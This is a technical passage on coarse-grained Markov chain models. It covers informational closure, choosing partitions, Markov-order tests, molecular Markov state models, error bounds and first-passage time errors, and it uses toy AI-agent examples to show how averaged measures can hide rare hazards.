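| Present coarse state | 0.233 |
| Present and previous coarse states | 0.231 |
| Whole coarse history | 0.228 |
| Present fine state | 0.180 |

The first row minus the third is D, about 0.005 bits. The first row minus the last is about 0.053 bits. So a perfect memory of the coarse path would recover only about 9 percent of the predictive information that the fitted chain lacks. Recovering the rest requires knowing whether the agent is being careful or sloppy. A developer who measured only D would see that a longer memory adds little, but might wrongly conclude that the coarse states are good.

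Rosas and colleagues call a coarse process informationally closed if its own past carries as much information about its future as the entire fine past does. The three-state cycle is closed because its coarse history reveals the fine state. The chain with the coin flip removed is also closed, but the agent isn't. A closed process doesn't have to be Markov with respect to its present coarse state, so it may still need a model with memory.

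Rosas and colleagues also prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, meaning that the coarse level retains every fine distinction that affects the coarse future. The equivalence supports conclusions about interventions only if the fine description is complete. If that description leaves out part of the agent's environment, closure supports only conclusions about prediction.

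Closure also doesn't guarantee that the coarse states are useful. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed. If we kept only the irrelevant coin from the earlier example, the result would be closed and exactly Markov, but useless.

### Choosing a partition by the information it keeps

These quantities can also help in choosing a partition. The best transition probabilities for a given partition are easy to find, but there are far too many possible partitions to try them all.

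Deng, Sun and colleagues proposed one method in *An Information-Theoretic Framework to Aggregate a Markov Chain*, and Deng, Mehta and Meyn developed it further in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Spectral Theory of Markov Chains*. To compare a coarse chain with the fine one, the method expands the coarse chain back to the fine states, dividing each group's probability among its members in proportion to how often the system visits them. It then looks for the partition that gives the smallest Kullback–Leibler rate between the fine chain and the expanded one. For two groups, an eigenvector associated with the slowest changes in the system gives an approximate solution. States with positive entries go in one group and the rest go in the other. To get more groups, the algorithm tries splitting each existing group this way and keeps the best split. On a chain of 100 states with five visible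 clusters, the error fell from 0.247 with one group to 0.105 with five, and further splits reduced it only slightly.

Amjad and colleagues show that this method preserves as much as possible of the information that one coarse state gives about the next, so it suits systems that move quickly within groups and rarely between them. Minimizing D itself needs a further constraint, because putting all the states in one group gives D = 0. Amjad and colleagues propose a cost function with an adjustable weight that balances making the coarse process Markov against preserving its dependence on the past.

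Geiger, Petrov and colleagues instead use the information bottleneck, a machine-learning method that compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Here it compresses the present fine state while keeping information about the next one. A greedy version starts with every state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger loses the least of this information.

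The method can miss a perfect partition, as one of their examples shows:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The partition that merges states 1 and 2 is strongly lumpable, because both move to 3 with probability 0.05. But the system usually alternates between 1 and 2, so merging them loses a lot of information about the next fine state. The bottleneck merges 2 and 3 instead, since both usually lead to 1. If state 3 is a hazard, the lumpable partition gives the exact risk at every step, while the bottleneck's partition groups the hazard with a safe state. Anyone using such a method for safety should require it to keep hazard states separate.

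### Measuring the loss on real trajectories

For a learned system we usually can't compute h(Y), but we can check whether one more step of history helps. The conditional mutual information between the next and previous coarse states, given the present one, is

I(Y₃; Y₁ | Y₂) = H(Y₃ | Y₂) − H(Y₃ | Y₂, Y₁).

The conditional mutual information can be estimated by counting triples of successive coarse states within each run and using their frequencies as probabilities. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (2025) describes it as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of three variables and any distribution in which they form a Markov chain. If it is above zero, the coarse process isn't first-order Markov. It is never larger than D, because it uses only one extra step of history. It accounts for the whole loss of 0.67 bits in the three-state cycle, but for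 just under half of the loss in the agent (0.0023 of 0.0048 bits).

Estimates from small samples are too high. If the coarse process really is Markov, the true value is zero, but in any finite sample the next state will by chance be slightly more common after one previous state than after another. The estimate counts every such imbalance as information, whichever direction it goes in, so the imbalances can't cancel out. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis (2013), in *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information*, give an approximate formula for the resulting bias with m coarse states and N observations:

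bias ≈ m(m − 1)² / 2N,

in units of 1.44 bits. With 1,000 observations, the bias is about 0.03 bits for four coarse states and 0.58 bits for ten. The first figure is already more than ten times the agent's true value.

The estimate therefore needs a baseline. Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis recompute it on randomly shuffled copies of the sequence, but shuffling also destroys the dependence on the present state, which a first-order chain is supposed to have. In *Exact test for Markov order*, Pethel and Hahs (2013) generate random sequences with the same transition counts, first state and last state as the data. One of their examples, with twelve binary observations, has 80 such sequences. If the real sequence shows more dependence on the previous state than 95 percent of the generated ones, we can reject the first-order model at the usual 5 percent level.

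This matters most when testing for longer memories. With 400 observations of a four-state process that had a memory of four steps, the standard chi-squared test wrongly rejected four steps as too short 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the exact test. The exact test also detected second-order memory in about 90 percent of cases with 50 observations, but Pethel and Hahs had deliberately made the memory strong. The agent's memory is much harder to detect. Its clearest sign is that harm never occurs one step after a restart, whereas its probability in the fitted chain is 4 percent. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 75 restarts without harm on the next step, which take roughly 2,000 steps.

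Some published checks of the Markov property are weaker evidence than they appear. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) fits a chain to the hidden states that it infers from language models' reasoning, and tests whether the one-step matrix predicts two-step moves better than it does in shuffled sequences. But shuffled sequences have no memory, so they are Markov chains too, and doing better than them doesn't rule out longer memory. The paper also compares models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against the number of parameters. BIC selects a first-order model in most runs of reasoning models. This is better evidence, though BIC tends to underestimate memory length when data are scarce. In Papapetrou and Kugiumtzis's simulations with two symbols and 500 observations, BIC identified the correct memory length in 69 of 100 runs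 when it was two steps, but in only one of 100 when it was five. Their own test was correct in 81 and 94 runs, respectively.

When observations are continuous, counting triples doesn't work. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes everything the current observation can predict, then tests whether past observations explain any of what remains.

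### Why a small average can hide a rare hazard

All these measures are averages over time, so a situation that rarely occurs contributes little, however dangerous it is. Suppose that one step in 1,000 occurs in a context where the agent causes harm with probability 0.1, that it never causes harm otherwise, and that the partition doesn't separate this context from the others. The fitted chain gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step, which is too low by a factor of 1,000 in the only context where harm can happen. Yet knowing the context would reduce the average uncertainty about the next coarse state by only 0.001 bits per step.

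Suppose the agent also chooses between two tools, and in half of its steps it picks the first tool with probability 0.6 and in the other half with probability 0.4. If the coarse states record the tool, knowing which half a step belongs to provides 0.029 bits of information, almost 30 times as much as knowing about the dangerous context. If a method can add only one more distinction and selects it by average information, it will include the tool preference rather than the dangerous context.

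In an example where a person walks to the exit of a building divided into 255 cells, Deng, Sun and colleagues' method splits the busy corridors into small groups and puts the rarely visited offices into large ones. This is sensible for describing typical movement, but a fire in one office would be hard to locate with the resulting model.

Amjad and colleagues' error bound has the same weakness. It limits how far the coarse chain's transition probabilities can be from those of any fine state, but it does so by dividing the average loss by the long-run frequency of the rarest fine state:

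ε = √(0.69 L / 2μ),

where L is the information in bits that the present fine state would add to the prediction and μ is that frequency. In the example, L is 0.001 and the agent is in the hazard state about once in 10,000 steps, so ε comes to about 1.9. Probabilities can't differ by more than one, so the bound says nothing.

One remedy is to measure the loss in each coarse state separately. *Validation of Markov state models using Shannon's entropy* (Park and Pande, 2006) uses entropy to find the least Markovian states of a molecular model so that they can be split. For safety, it also makes sense to compare predicted and observed harm separately in each context suspected of being dangerous.

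Another is to use Rényi divergence instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio between true and modeled probabilities rather than its logarithm, so a few very large ratios can dominate the result. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that Kullback–Leibler divergence gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities, and proposes Rényi divergence for rare events. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, use it to bound how much a rare event's probability can change when a model's parameters change. For the dangerous context above, the divergence rises from 0.001 bits to 0.14 at order two and 3.3 at order three. Estimating it still requires data from the dangerous context, which ordinary runs reach only once in 1,000 steps.

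## How do molecular scientists build and test such models?

A simulation of a protein moves its atoms forward in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so it needs a trillion steps to cover one millisecond, which is how long some proteins take to fold. A single run of this length is rarely practical, but chemists can run thousands of short simulations in parallel. A Markov state model combines these short runs. If some runs move from state A to state B and others from B to C, the model's transition matrix gives a probability of getting from A to C, even though no single run went from A to C.

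Runs joined in this way must start from representative points. Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2012), in *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, explain that the runs leaving a coarse state should start from its local equilibrium, the long-run distribution over the fine states within it. If they do, the one-step probabilities and the stationary distribution are correct apart from estimation error. Predictions over several steps are approximate, because they come from multiplying the matrix by itself.

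### From simulations to a transition matrix

*Integrated NMR and MD structure and dynamics of the stem–loop-II motif (s2m)*, a study of a small piece of RNA from the virus that causes COVID-19, follows the usual steps. The first is to choose features, which are numbers that describe the molecule's shape in each snapshot. The study used the angles of rotation around chemical bonds in a loop of five RNA units. Distances between atoms are another common choice. A model can't recover information that its features omit. For example, Prinz and colleagues warn that a protein's backbone angles are a poor choice when large side chains matter.

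The next step reduces the features to a few slow coordinates. Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) finds weighted sums of the features whose present values best predict their values one lag time later. These sums change slowly, because a quantity that fluctuates quickly, such as a vibrating angle, soon loses any relation to its past. A clustering algorithm then groups snapshots with similar coordinates. The RNA study used k-means, which places a chosen number of centers among the data and assigns each snapshot to the nearest one. This produced 300 coarse states, which chemists call microstates.

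The researchers then chose a lag time of about 30 nanoseconds, using a test described below, and estimated the transition matrix by counting moves between states. Analysts usually count with a sliding window. If they save a snapshot every nanosecond, they compare snapshots 0 and 30, then 1 and 31, and so on. This uses all the data, but the overlapping pairs aren't independent, so error bars that treat them as independent are too narrow. Prinz and colleagues recommend using overlapping pairs for the estimate and non-overlapping pairs for its uncertainty.

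When a model has many coarse states, even a small correction for missing data can dominate the estimated probabilities. Suppose a model has 1,000 states, and 50 of the 100 observed moves out of one state lead to the same destination. Adding one to the count for every possible destination changes the estimated probability of that move from 50 percent to 51/1,100, or less than 5 percent.

Finally, the RNA study grouped its 300 microstates into six long-lived macrostates with PCCA+, an algorithm that puts states together if they have similar entries in the eigenvectors for the slowest changes. The smaller model is easier to understand, but Prinz, Keller and Noé (2011), in *Probing molecular kinetics with Markov models*, stress that the purpose of such a grouping is "purely illustrative". They advise using the full model for calculations, because merging its states generally makes the approximation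 worse. A developer could likewise use merged states to draw a readable diagram of an agent's behavior, and the full model to estimate risk.

### Why it can work without lumpability

Nothing in these steps makes the partition lumpable. The method relies instead on the system forgetting where it is inside a coarse state before it leaves. If it does, the path by which it entered soon stops mattering. Aristoff and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality that should hold for every coarse state:

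t_relax ≪ τ ≪ t_exit.

Here t_relax is the time the system takes to reach local equilibrium inside the coarse state, τ is the lag time, and t_exit is the time it then takes to leave. If the lag is too short, the coarse process still has memory. If it is too long, the model skips events that may be important. A single lag time may not satisfy both conditions for every coarse state.

Prinz and colleagues show how a short lag leads to wrong predictions by simulating a particle that moves between two valleys separated by a hill. They treat each valley as a coarse state and start the particle in the left one. After 250 steps, it has a 5 percent chance of being in the right valley. A chain with a lag of 250 steps predicts a 9.5 percent chance after 500 steps, but the true figure is 8.8 percent. The prediction is too high because a particle that has just crossed is still near the top of the hill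 and often slips back, while the chain gives it the same chance of returning as one that has settled in the new valley.

Long-lived regions like these valleys are called metastable, and they affect the eigenvalues of the fine chain's transition matrix. Any starting distribution differs from the stationary one by a sum of patterns, each of which is multiplied by its own eigenvalue at every step. A pattern with an eigenvalue near 1 therefore shrinks slowly. A system with a few metastable regions has a few eigenvalues near 1, then a gap, then much smaller ones. The eigenvalues near 1 correspond to moves between regions, and the smaller ones correspond to settling within them.

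The walker on eight positions from the first section has no such gap. Its largest eigenvalues are 1, 0.949, 0.805 and 0.588, and it stays in a middle pair of positions for only three steps on average. If a door between positions 4 and 5 lets the walker through with probability 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 3, the first three eigenvalues become 1, 0.995 and 0.805. With each side of the door as one coarse state, the walker settles within a state in about five steps but stays there for 400 on average, so there is a wide range of lag times to choose from between the two.

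### Do the timescales level off?

An eigenvalue estimated at lag τ gives an implied timescale,

t = −τ / ln λ(τ),

which is the time in which the corresponding pattern shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. It is a property of the system, so it shouldn't depend on the lag that the analyst happens to choose. The usual procedure is to build models at many lags, plot their timescales, and pick the shortest lag after which the curves are flat. The table gives the slowest timescale for the two walkers with unlimited data.

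| Lag (steps) | No door, four pairs | Door, two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 199 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 201 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 204 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 206 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 208 |
| 50 | 18.9 | 209 |
| True value | 19.2 | 210 |

With the door, even a lag of one step gives a timescale within about 5 percent of the true value. Without it, a one-step lag gives only half the true value, and the lag must be about 15 steps to get within 5 percent. By then, the slow pattern has shrunk to less than half its size.

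A flat curve can be misleading. Prinz and colleagues point out that convergence of the slowest timescales "is not a test of Markovianity", because a process can have constant timescales while its eigenvectors still change with the lag. Some of the convergence in the table also comes from the way the timescale is calculated. At all lags of five steps or more, merging positions into pairs makes the walker's slowest eigenvalue about 4 percent too low. Dividing by a longer lag spreads this fixed error over more steps, so the estimated timescale becomes more accurate even though the partition is no better.

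The test also can't reveal a slow process that the coarse states don't capture or that never occurred in the data. If none of the runs reached a hazard, the curves can be perfectly flat even though the model leaves that hazard out.

### Does the chain predict its own future?

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks predictions more directly. If the coarse process is Markov, then taking n steps with the matrix for lag τ should give the same result as the matrix estimated directly at lag nτ:

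T(τ)ⁿ ≈ T(nτ).

For large models, Prinz and colleagues suggest comparing a few probabilities instead of whole matrices. One example is the probability that a system starting in a given set of states is in that set at various later times. They also advise against comparing only τ with 2τ, because errors that are small at first can grow.

Suppose the walker without a door starts in the first pair, equally likely to be in either position. After ten steps, it has a 52 percent chance of being in that pair, but the chain with a lag of one step predicts 41 percent. With the door, the walker has an 81.0 percent chance of still being in its original room after 100 steps, and the one-step chain predicts 80.3 percent. The test therefore rejects the first model and accepts the second, unless there is enough data to detect such a small difference.

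The comparison is informative only at times shorter than the slowest relaxation time. After 100 steps, the walker without a door is in the first pair with probability 25.2 percent, and the faulty chain predicts 25.0 percent. By then the walker's position barely depends on where it started, and even a poor chain gets the stationary distribution right.

A Markov model can pass a test at a long lag without describing how the system moves. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (Qaisrani, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) simulates six particles hopping around a ring of twelve sites and models the motion of a single particle with one state per site. This model passes at any lag if the particles ignore each other, but if each site can hold only one particle, it passes only when the lag is so long that every starting site gives nearly the same probabilities.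 A full description needs a state for each of the 924 possible arrangements of the particles. A model that follows one AI agent while others compete with it for the same tools could have the same problem.

Rare hazards are difficult to test because the data are noisy. For a probability p at n lag steps, estimated from N overlapping pairs, Prinz and colleagues approximate the standard error as √(n p(1 − p) / N). With p = 0.001, n = 10 and N = 10,000, the standard error is also about 0.001, so a chain that predicts zero risk and one that predicts twice the true risk are both about one standard error from the truth. A chain can also pass the test while being wrong about a state the data never reached, because both sides of the comparison use the same runs.

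### How large can the error be?

Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010), in *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, prove a bound on the error with unlimited data. They measure the error E(k) as the largest difference between the true and predicted distributions over coarse states after k lag steps, using a norm that weights states by their long-run probabilities. Their bound is

E(k) ≤ min{2, (mδ + η) [√m (k − 1)δ + η(1 − ηᵏ⁻¹)/(1 − η)]} λᵏ.

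The analyst chooses m, the number of slow processes to capture, and λ is the eigenvalue of the slowest one over one lag τ. The projection error δ is the largest error in approximating any of these processes' eigenvectors by a function that is constant on each coarse state. The quantity η is exp(−τΔ), where Δ is the difference in decay rate between the slowest process and the slowest one left out. A better partition reduces δ, and a longer lag reduces η. The bound is zero after one lag step, where the chain is exact, and shrinks again at long times, when every starting point leads to the stationary distribution.

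In their two-valley example, crossing between the valleys has a timescale of about 5 time units, and everything else finishes within about 0.06. Raising the lag from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces η from 0.2 to 0.0003. The error stays below 0.1 with either two well-chosen coarse states and a lag of 0.3 or five states and a lag of 0.15.

An error E of 0.1 may be acceptable for a molecule but too large for predicting a rare hazard. Suppose the system spends half its time in the starting coarse state and one step in 10,000 in the hazard state. The definition of the norm then implies that the predicted probability of being in the hazard state at a given later time can be off by up to E × √(0.0001/0.5), or 0.0014 when E is 0.1. That is 14 times the hazard's long-run probability. The bound also doesn't cover first-passage times, which have their own biases.

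The result for timescales is simpler. Prinz and colleagues use a theorem from *Estimating the Eigenvalue Error of Markov State Models*, by Djurdjevac, Sarich and Schütte, to show that the relative error in the slowest eigenvalue is at most δ², where δ is now the projection error for that process alone. For the walker without a door, δ² is 0.038, which explains the loss of about 4 percent. The error always makes slow processes look faster than they are.

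These results led to the advice to put small states near the top of the hill, where a slow eigenvector changes quickly, even if the system leaves those states almost at once. Inside a valley the eigenvector is nearly flat, so small states are less useful there. Researchers had previously looked for the most metastable partition, the one whose coarse states the system leaves least often. In the two-valley simulation by Prinz and colleagues, a model with two states needs a lag of about 2,000 steps to estimate the timescale to within 3 percent. A model with ten equal states needs about 1,500, and one with six states whose boundaries are concentrated near the hilltop needs about 500. In the household example, asking whether the user has called would create a short-lived state of this kind.

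### Scoring partitions by their slow processes

The true eigenvectors are usually unknown, so analysts can't compute δ directly. *A variational approach to modeling slow processes in stochastic dynamical systems* (2012) gives a way to compare partitions without them. Take any function f of the state with a long-run mean of zero and a variance of one, and measure how strongly its value now correlates with its value one lag later. For a reversible system (one whose movie looks statistically the same when played backward),

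E[f(xₜ) f(xₜ₊τ)] ≤ λ₂(τ),

where λ₂ is the largest eigenvalue below 1. To see why, write f as a combination of eigenvectors. The correlation is then an average of their eigenvalues, with weights that add up to one, and an average can't exceed its largest member. The two sides are equal when f is the slowest eigenvector itself.

A partition allows only functions that are constant on each coarse state, and the best of these has a correlation equal to the fitted chain's own eigenvalue. So if two partitions use the same lag and enough data, the one with the larger eigenvalue captures the slowest process better. Many short runs are enough to estimate the correlation if they represent the long-run distribution. With little data, a fine partition can score well by fitting noise, so it is safer to compute the score on runs that were not used to choose the partition.

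Partitions score higher when they capture slow processes, whether or not those processes are dangerous. If an operator restarts an agent one step after each accident, accidents are brief and may contribute almost nothing to the slow processes. The best-scoring partition could then group accidents with normal operation, so here too the analyst has to keep hazard states separate.

### An approximation without a gap

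The bound of Sarich and colleagues works best when there is a clear gap between slow and fast processes. Fornace and Lindsey (2025), in *An approximation theory for Markov chain compression*, need no gap. Instead of sorting states into groups, they select some of the original states as representatives. They describe every other state by its probabilities of reaching each representative before the others, which are committors. For the simplest version of their method, the error in the transition probabilities over a time t, again in a weighted norm, is at most

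(3√3 / 2π) ε / t ≈ 0.83 ε / t,

where ε is roughly the slowest timescale that the representatives fail to capture. An error of at most 0.01 is therefore guaranteed from about 83ε onward. At very short times the bound says nothing, because the missing fast processes are still under way. Adding representatives never increases ε, and a fast algorithm finds a nearly optimal set.

This version can produce invalid transition probabilities. A second version always produces valid ones, but its guarantee weakens as the number of representatives grows. Both require a reversible chain with known transition rates between all its states, so they suit a large simulator with a complete list of states better than the logs of a language-model agent.

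### What learned systems may lack

*Optimal data-driven estimation of generalized Markov state models for non-equilibrium dynamics* (Koltai, Wu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three ways in which the standard theory can fail. The system may not be reversible, the data may not represent the system's long-run behavior, or the system's rules may change over time. A learned system can have all three problems at once.

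Reversibility means that in the long run the system moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i. Molecules in equilibrium must obey this. If they went around some loop more often in one direction than in the other, a machine could extract work from that motion, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. No such law applies to an agent that pursues a task. It cannot unsend an email, for example, and while its context window is filling up it never returns to an earlier fine-grained state.

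The agent from the second section, which always restarts with a careful step after harm, shows how this can break a standard test. If we merge careful and sloppy steps into "working", the two-state chain has an eigenvalue of −0.04 at lags of one and two steps, and it stays negative at every longer lag. It is negative because a second accident is less likely than usual just after a restart. A reversible system can never have a negative eigenvalue at a lag of two steps. The implied timescale depends on the eigenvalue's logarithm, which isn't a real number when the eigenvalue is negative, so there is no timescale to plot. Some analysts use the absolute value instead, but here that gives 0.3 steps at lag 1 and 1.8 at lag 10, while the agent's slowest process has a timescale of 3.3 steps.

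Software for modeling molecules can also require its estimates to be reversible, which makes better use of scarce data. Applying this constraint to the full three-state agent would be a serious mistake. A careful step always follows harm, so a reversible model would have to include moves from careful steps directly to harm, which never happen.

The second condition, equilibrium, fails for most agents because their runs start with a new task and soon end. If success and failure are absorbing states, the only long-run behavior is to stay in one of them, and the behavior of interest happens before that. Starting a new task whenever one ends gives the process a stationary distribution but doesn't make it reversible. The third condition fails when a developer updates the model or its users change their habits. Koltai and colleagues explain that the metastable regions may move in such cases. They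 look instead for coherent sets, which are groups of states whose membership can change over time while most trajectories stay inside them.

Some of the theory holds without reversibility. The theorem of Sarich and colleagues requires only that the slow eigenvalues are real, that their eigenvectors are orthogonal, and that the slow and fast parts of the dynamics don't mix, though it isn't clear which irreversible systems qualify. Berglund (2023) doesn't assume reversibility either. *Reducing metastable continuous-space Markov chains to Markov chains on a finite set* covers systems that would settle at one of N stable points if there were no noise. If the noise is weak enough and some technical conditions hold, N eigenvalues are extremely close to 1, and an N-state chain accurately describes the moves between the points at all times. The result might apply to a robot controller with a few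 stable behaviors and small random disturbances, but a language model that samples its words at random is much further from the weak-noise case.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test doesn't require reversibility either, so it is easier to apply to learned systems than implied timescales are, and researchers have begun to use it on language models. However, even a perfect Markov chain can fail the test if the analyst drops runs that end early. For example, if half the runs finish within ten steps and the analyst leaves them out when estimating the ten-step matrix, that matrix describes only the longer runs. Counting each finished run as remaining in its final state avoids this problem.

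## Which predictions go wrong even with unlimited data?

A fitted chain can predict exactly how much time a system spends in each coarse state and still be wrong about how soon it reaches a hazard. More data doesn't help, because the two predictions require different transition probabilities and the chain has only one set. In the example from Aristoff and colleagues mentioned in the first section, a walker on eight positions takes 60 steps to complete a trip that takes 36 in the coarse chain. The example is small enough to solve by hand and to find the source of the 24-step difference.

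### Why the long-run shares come out right

At each step the walker moves left, moves right or stays put, each with probability 1/3. At the two ends, a blocked move becomes a stay. In the long run the walker spends an eighth of its time at each position. The coarse-grained model merges positions 1 and 2 into pair A, 3 and 4 into B, 5 and 6 into C, and 7 and 8 into D. A walker in B can move to C only from position 4, where it spends half of its time in B, so the probability of moving from B to C is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The other transition probabilities are calculated the same way.

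| From | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Every column of the transition matrix sums to one, so a chain that is equally likely to be in each pair stays that way. The chain correctly gives each pair a long-run share of one quarter.

With any partition, the fitted chain reproduces the observed share of time spent in each coarse state. The share of time in one state, multiplied by the fitted probability of moving from it to another, is the share of all steps that make that move. Adding up the moves into a state gives the share of steps that end there, which in a long run is the share of time spent there. This argument holds at any lag time and doesn't use the Markov property, so reproducing the observed shares is not evidence that the coarse process is Markov.

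The argument needs the right weights, meaning that the fine states within each coarse state must appear in the data as often as they do in the long run. Suppose an analyst studies pair B with single-step runs that all start at position 3. None of them can reach C, so the fitted chain never moves right from B and predicts that a walker starting in A will never reach the other half of the row. In contrast, *Markov-Type State Models to Describe Non-Markovian Dynamics* reports that a 300-microsecond simulation of a small protein, HP35, gave nearly the same model when cut into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds each. But the pieces started in suitable places only because they came from a long run in which the protein had folded and unfolded many times.

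### Where 24 steps went

Let h(x) be the average number of steps from position x until the walker first enters pair D, at position 7. Looking one step ahead gives

h(x) = 1 + [h(x − 1) + h(x) + h(x + 1)] / 3,

which rearranges to h(x) − h(x + 1) = h(x − 1) − h(x) + 3. At the left end, h(1) − h(2) = 3. The successive differences are therefore 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, and since h(7) = 0, the time from position 2 is 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 = 60 steps. The same calculation with the coarse matrix gives differences of 6, 12 and 18, so the chain's time from A is 36 steps.

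The chance of reaching D before A rises evenly between positions 2 and 7, by 0.2 per position, because the walker has no preferred direction. In the coarse chain, it rises by 1/3 from each pair to the next.

| Pair | Real steps to D, from each position | Fitted chain | Real chance of D before A, from each position | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63, 60 | 36 | – | – |
| B | 54, 45 | 30 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.33 |
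| C | 33, 18 | 18 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.67 |

The fitted chain assumes that a walker in C is equally likely to be at position 5 or 6. This holds only as a long-run average over walkers going from A to D and walkers coming back. A walker on its way to D enters C at position 5 and often returns to B, so it spends twice as much time at 5 as at 6. A walker on its way back to A enters C at position 6 and spends a third more time there than at 5.

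To describe only the outward trips, we can send the walker back to position 2 on the step after it reaches D. Chemists call this a source–sink process, with A as the source and D as the sink. Its long-run weights for positions 1 to 8 are 15, 15, 12, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0, each divided by 61. The walker is in D for one step in 61, so a round trip averages 61 steps. One of those steps is the return, so the outward trip averages 60. If we instead build the coarse matrix from the ordinary long-run weights and add the return to A afterwards, the chain is in D for one step in 37, which gives an average outward trip of 36 steps.

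Computing the matrix from the source–sink weights changes only two rows apart from D's. From B, the probability of moving right falls from 1/6 to 1/7 and that of moving left rises to 4/21. From C, the probability of moving right falls to 1/9 and that of moving left rises to 2/9. Aristoff and colleagues give an exact formula that shows how much each of these differences matters. It multiplies the error in a row by the time the chain predicts after each possible move, and then by the average number of visits to that coarse state per trip:

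- In B, the original chain moves right instead of left 1/42 too often. By its own reckoning, that saves 36 − 18 = 18 steps each time. Over 21 visits the loss is 21 × 18/42 = 9 steps.
- In C, it moves to D instead of back to B 1/18 too often, which saves 30 steps each time. Over 9 visits the loss is 9 × 30/18 = 15 steps.

Together these account for all 24 missing steps. Pair C contributes more than B, even though it is visited less often, because its error is larger and cuts off the rest of the trip. The wrong probabilities are each off by at most 6 percentage points, but the predicted time is 40 percent too short.

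### No single matrix answers everything

Russo, Copperman and colleagues (*Unbiased estimation of equilibrium, rates, and committors from Markov state model analysis*, 2021) proved that each matrix is exact for the quantity that matches its weights. The ordinary matrix gives the long-run shares, and the source–sink matrix gives the mean first-passage time from source to sink. They compared fine and coarse models by exact calculation instead of simulating trajectories, so sampling noise can't explain the errors they found in mismatched models.

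The source–sink matrix can give the wrong travel time from an intermediate state. For the walker, it correctly predicts 60 steps from A to D, but it predicts 39 from C, when even the farther position in C needs only 33. The prediction from A is correct because the matrix gives the exact long-run share of time in D, which determines the length of the whole trip but not the time remaining from an intermediate state, and no similar quantity guarantees that time.

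Calculating committors requires both matrices. In a reversible system, the chance of reaching A before D from a coarse state is proportional to that state's share of time in the source–sink process divided by its ordinary share. The source–sink shares of A, B and C are in the ratio 30:21:9, and their ordinary shares are equal. Since the chance is 1 from A, it is 21/30 = 0.7 from B and 9/30 = 0.3 from C. The chance of reaching D first is therefore 0.3 from B and 0.7 from C, which are the correct averages over the two positions in each pair.

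The fitted chain's values of 0.33 and 0.67 are close to these averages. For B, more is lost by using one number for both a position with a chance of 0.2 and one with a chance of 0.4. A better estimate of the average can't recover this difference. The proof also relies on reversibility, so the formula isn't generally valid for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

### What a longer lag time can repair

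With a longer lag, the side of a pair the walker came from has less effect on where it is next seen. But observing the walker only every ten steps misses visits to D that begin and end between observations. Aristoff and colleagues point out that this generally makes the measured first-passage time longer, so a model and the data it is checked against must use the same interval. The table uses the same interval for both and measures time from when the walker is first seen in A after a visit to D.

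| Lag (steps) | Real mean time until seen in D | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 2 | 65 | 54 |
| 5 | 74 | 69 |
| 10 | 88 | 86 |
| 20 | 116 | 115 |

At a lag of 20, the chain predicts to within 1 percent when someone checking every 20 steps will first see the walker in D, but this is almost twice the time the walker takes to get there. At a lag of three, the chain gives 59.6 steps, close to the original 60. This is a coincidence, since the real time when checking every three steps is 68. An analyst who tuned the lag until the answer looked right would miss that the delay from checking every three steps and the chain's underestimate of the resulting time nearly cancel.

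Missing visits between observations is less of a problem when the hazard ends the run, because the next observation will still show it. When the hazard is brief, such as an agent exposing a password and then deleting it, the missed visits may be the ones that matter. *Error Breakdown and Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamical Quantities in Markov State Models* (2025) describes an estimator that stops each trajectory as soon as it reaches a boundary state, so that a long lag can't skip over the event.

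Long lags work better for correlations, which measure how strongly the present state is related to a later one. A walker that starts in A, equally likely to be at either of A's positions, has a 39.8 percent chance of being in A 20 steps later. A chain with a lag of ten steps gives 39.2 percent. However, the same chain would be a poor model of how the walker gets from A to D, because it jumps straight there with probability 3 percent, whereas every real walker passes through B and C.

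### Evidence from proteins

*What Markov State Models Can and Cannot Do* (2021) tested whether this difference matters in practice. It took protein-folding models that had passed the standard validation tests and compared their predictions with first-passage times and folding pathways read directly from the simulated trajectories. The models accurately reproduced correlations that decay more slowly than the lag time, but they reproduced first-passage times and pathways reliably only if the system stayed in each coarse state for longer than the lag time, which the paper calls "a much stricter requirement".

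In Russo and colleagues' summary of the protein results, the model predicted folding times accurately only at fairly long lags, about 100 nanoseconds. It predicted pathways inaccurately because they usually depend on faster movements. Both predictions improved when the model also recorded which end state, folded or unfolded, each trajectory had visited last. This record separates outward trips from return trips, as the source–sink weights do for the walker.

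This kind of comparison needs simulations long enough to contain complete folding events. It therefore can't cover the slowest proteins, for which chemists most need a model that joins short runs together. Because the reference values also come from simulation, the comparison tests the coarse-graining and not whether real proteins behave this way. This is reasonable here, since a chain that misrepresents the trajectories it was built from has failed however accurate the simulation was.

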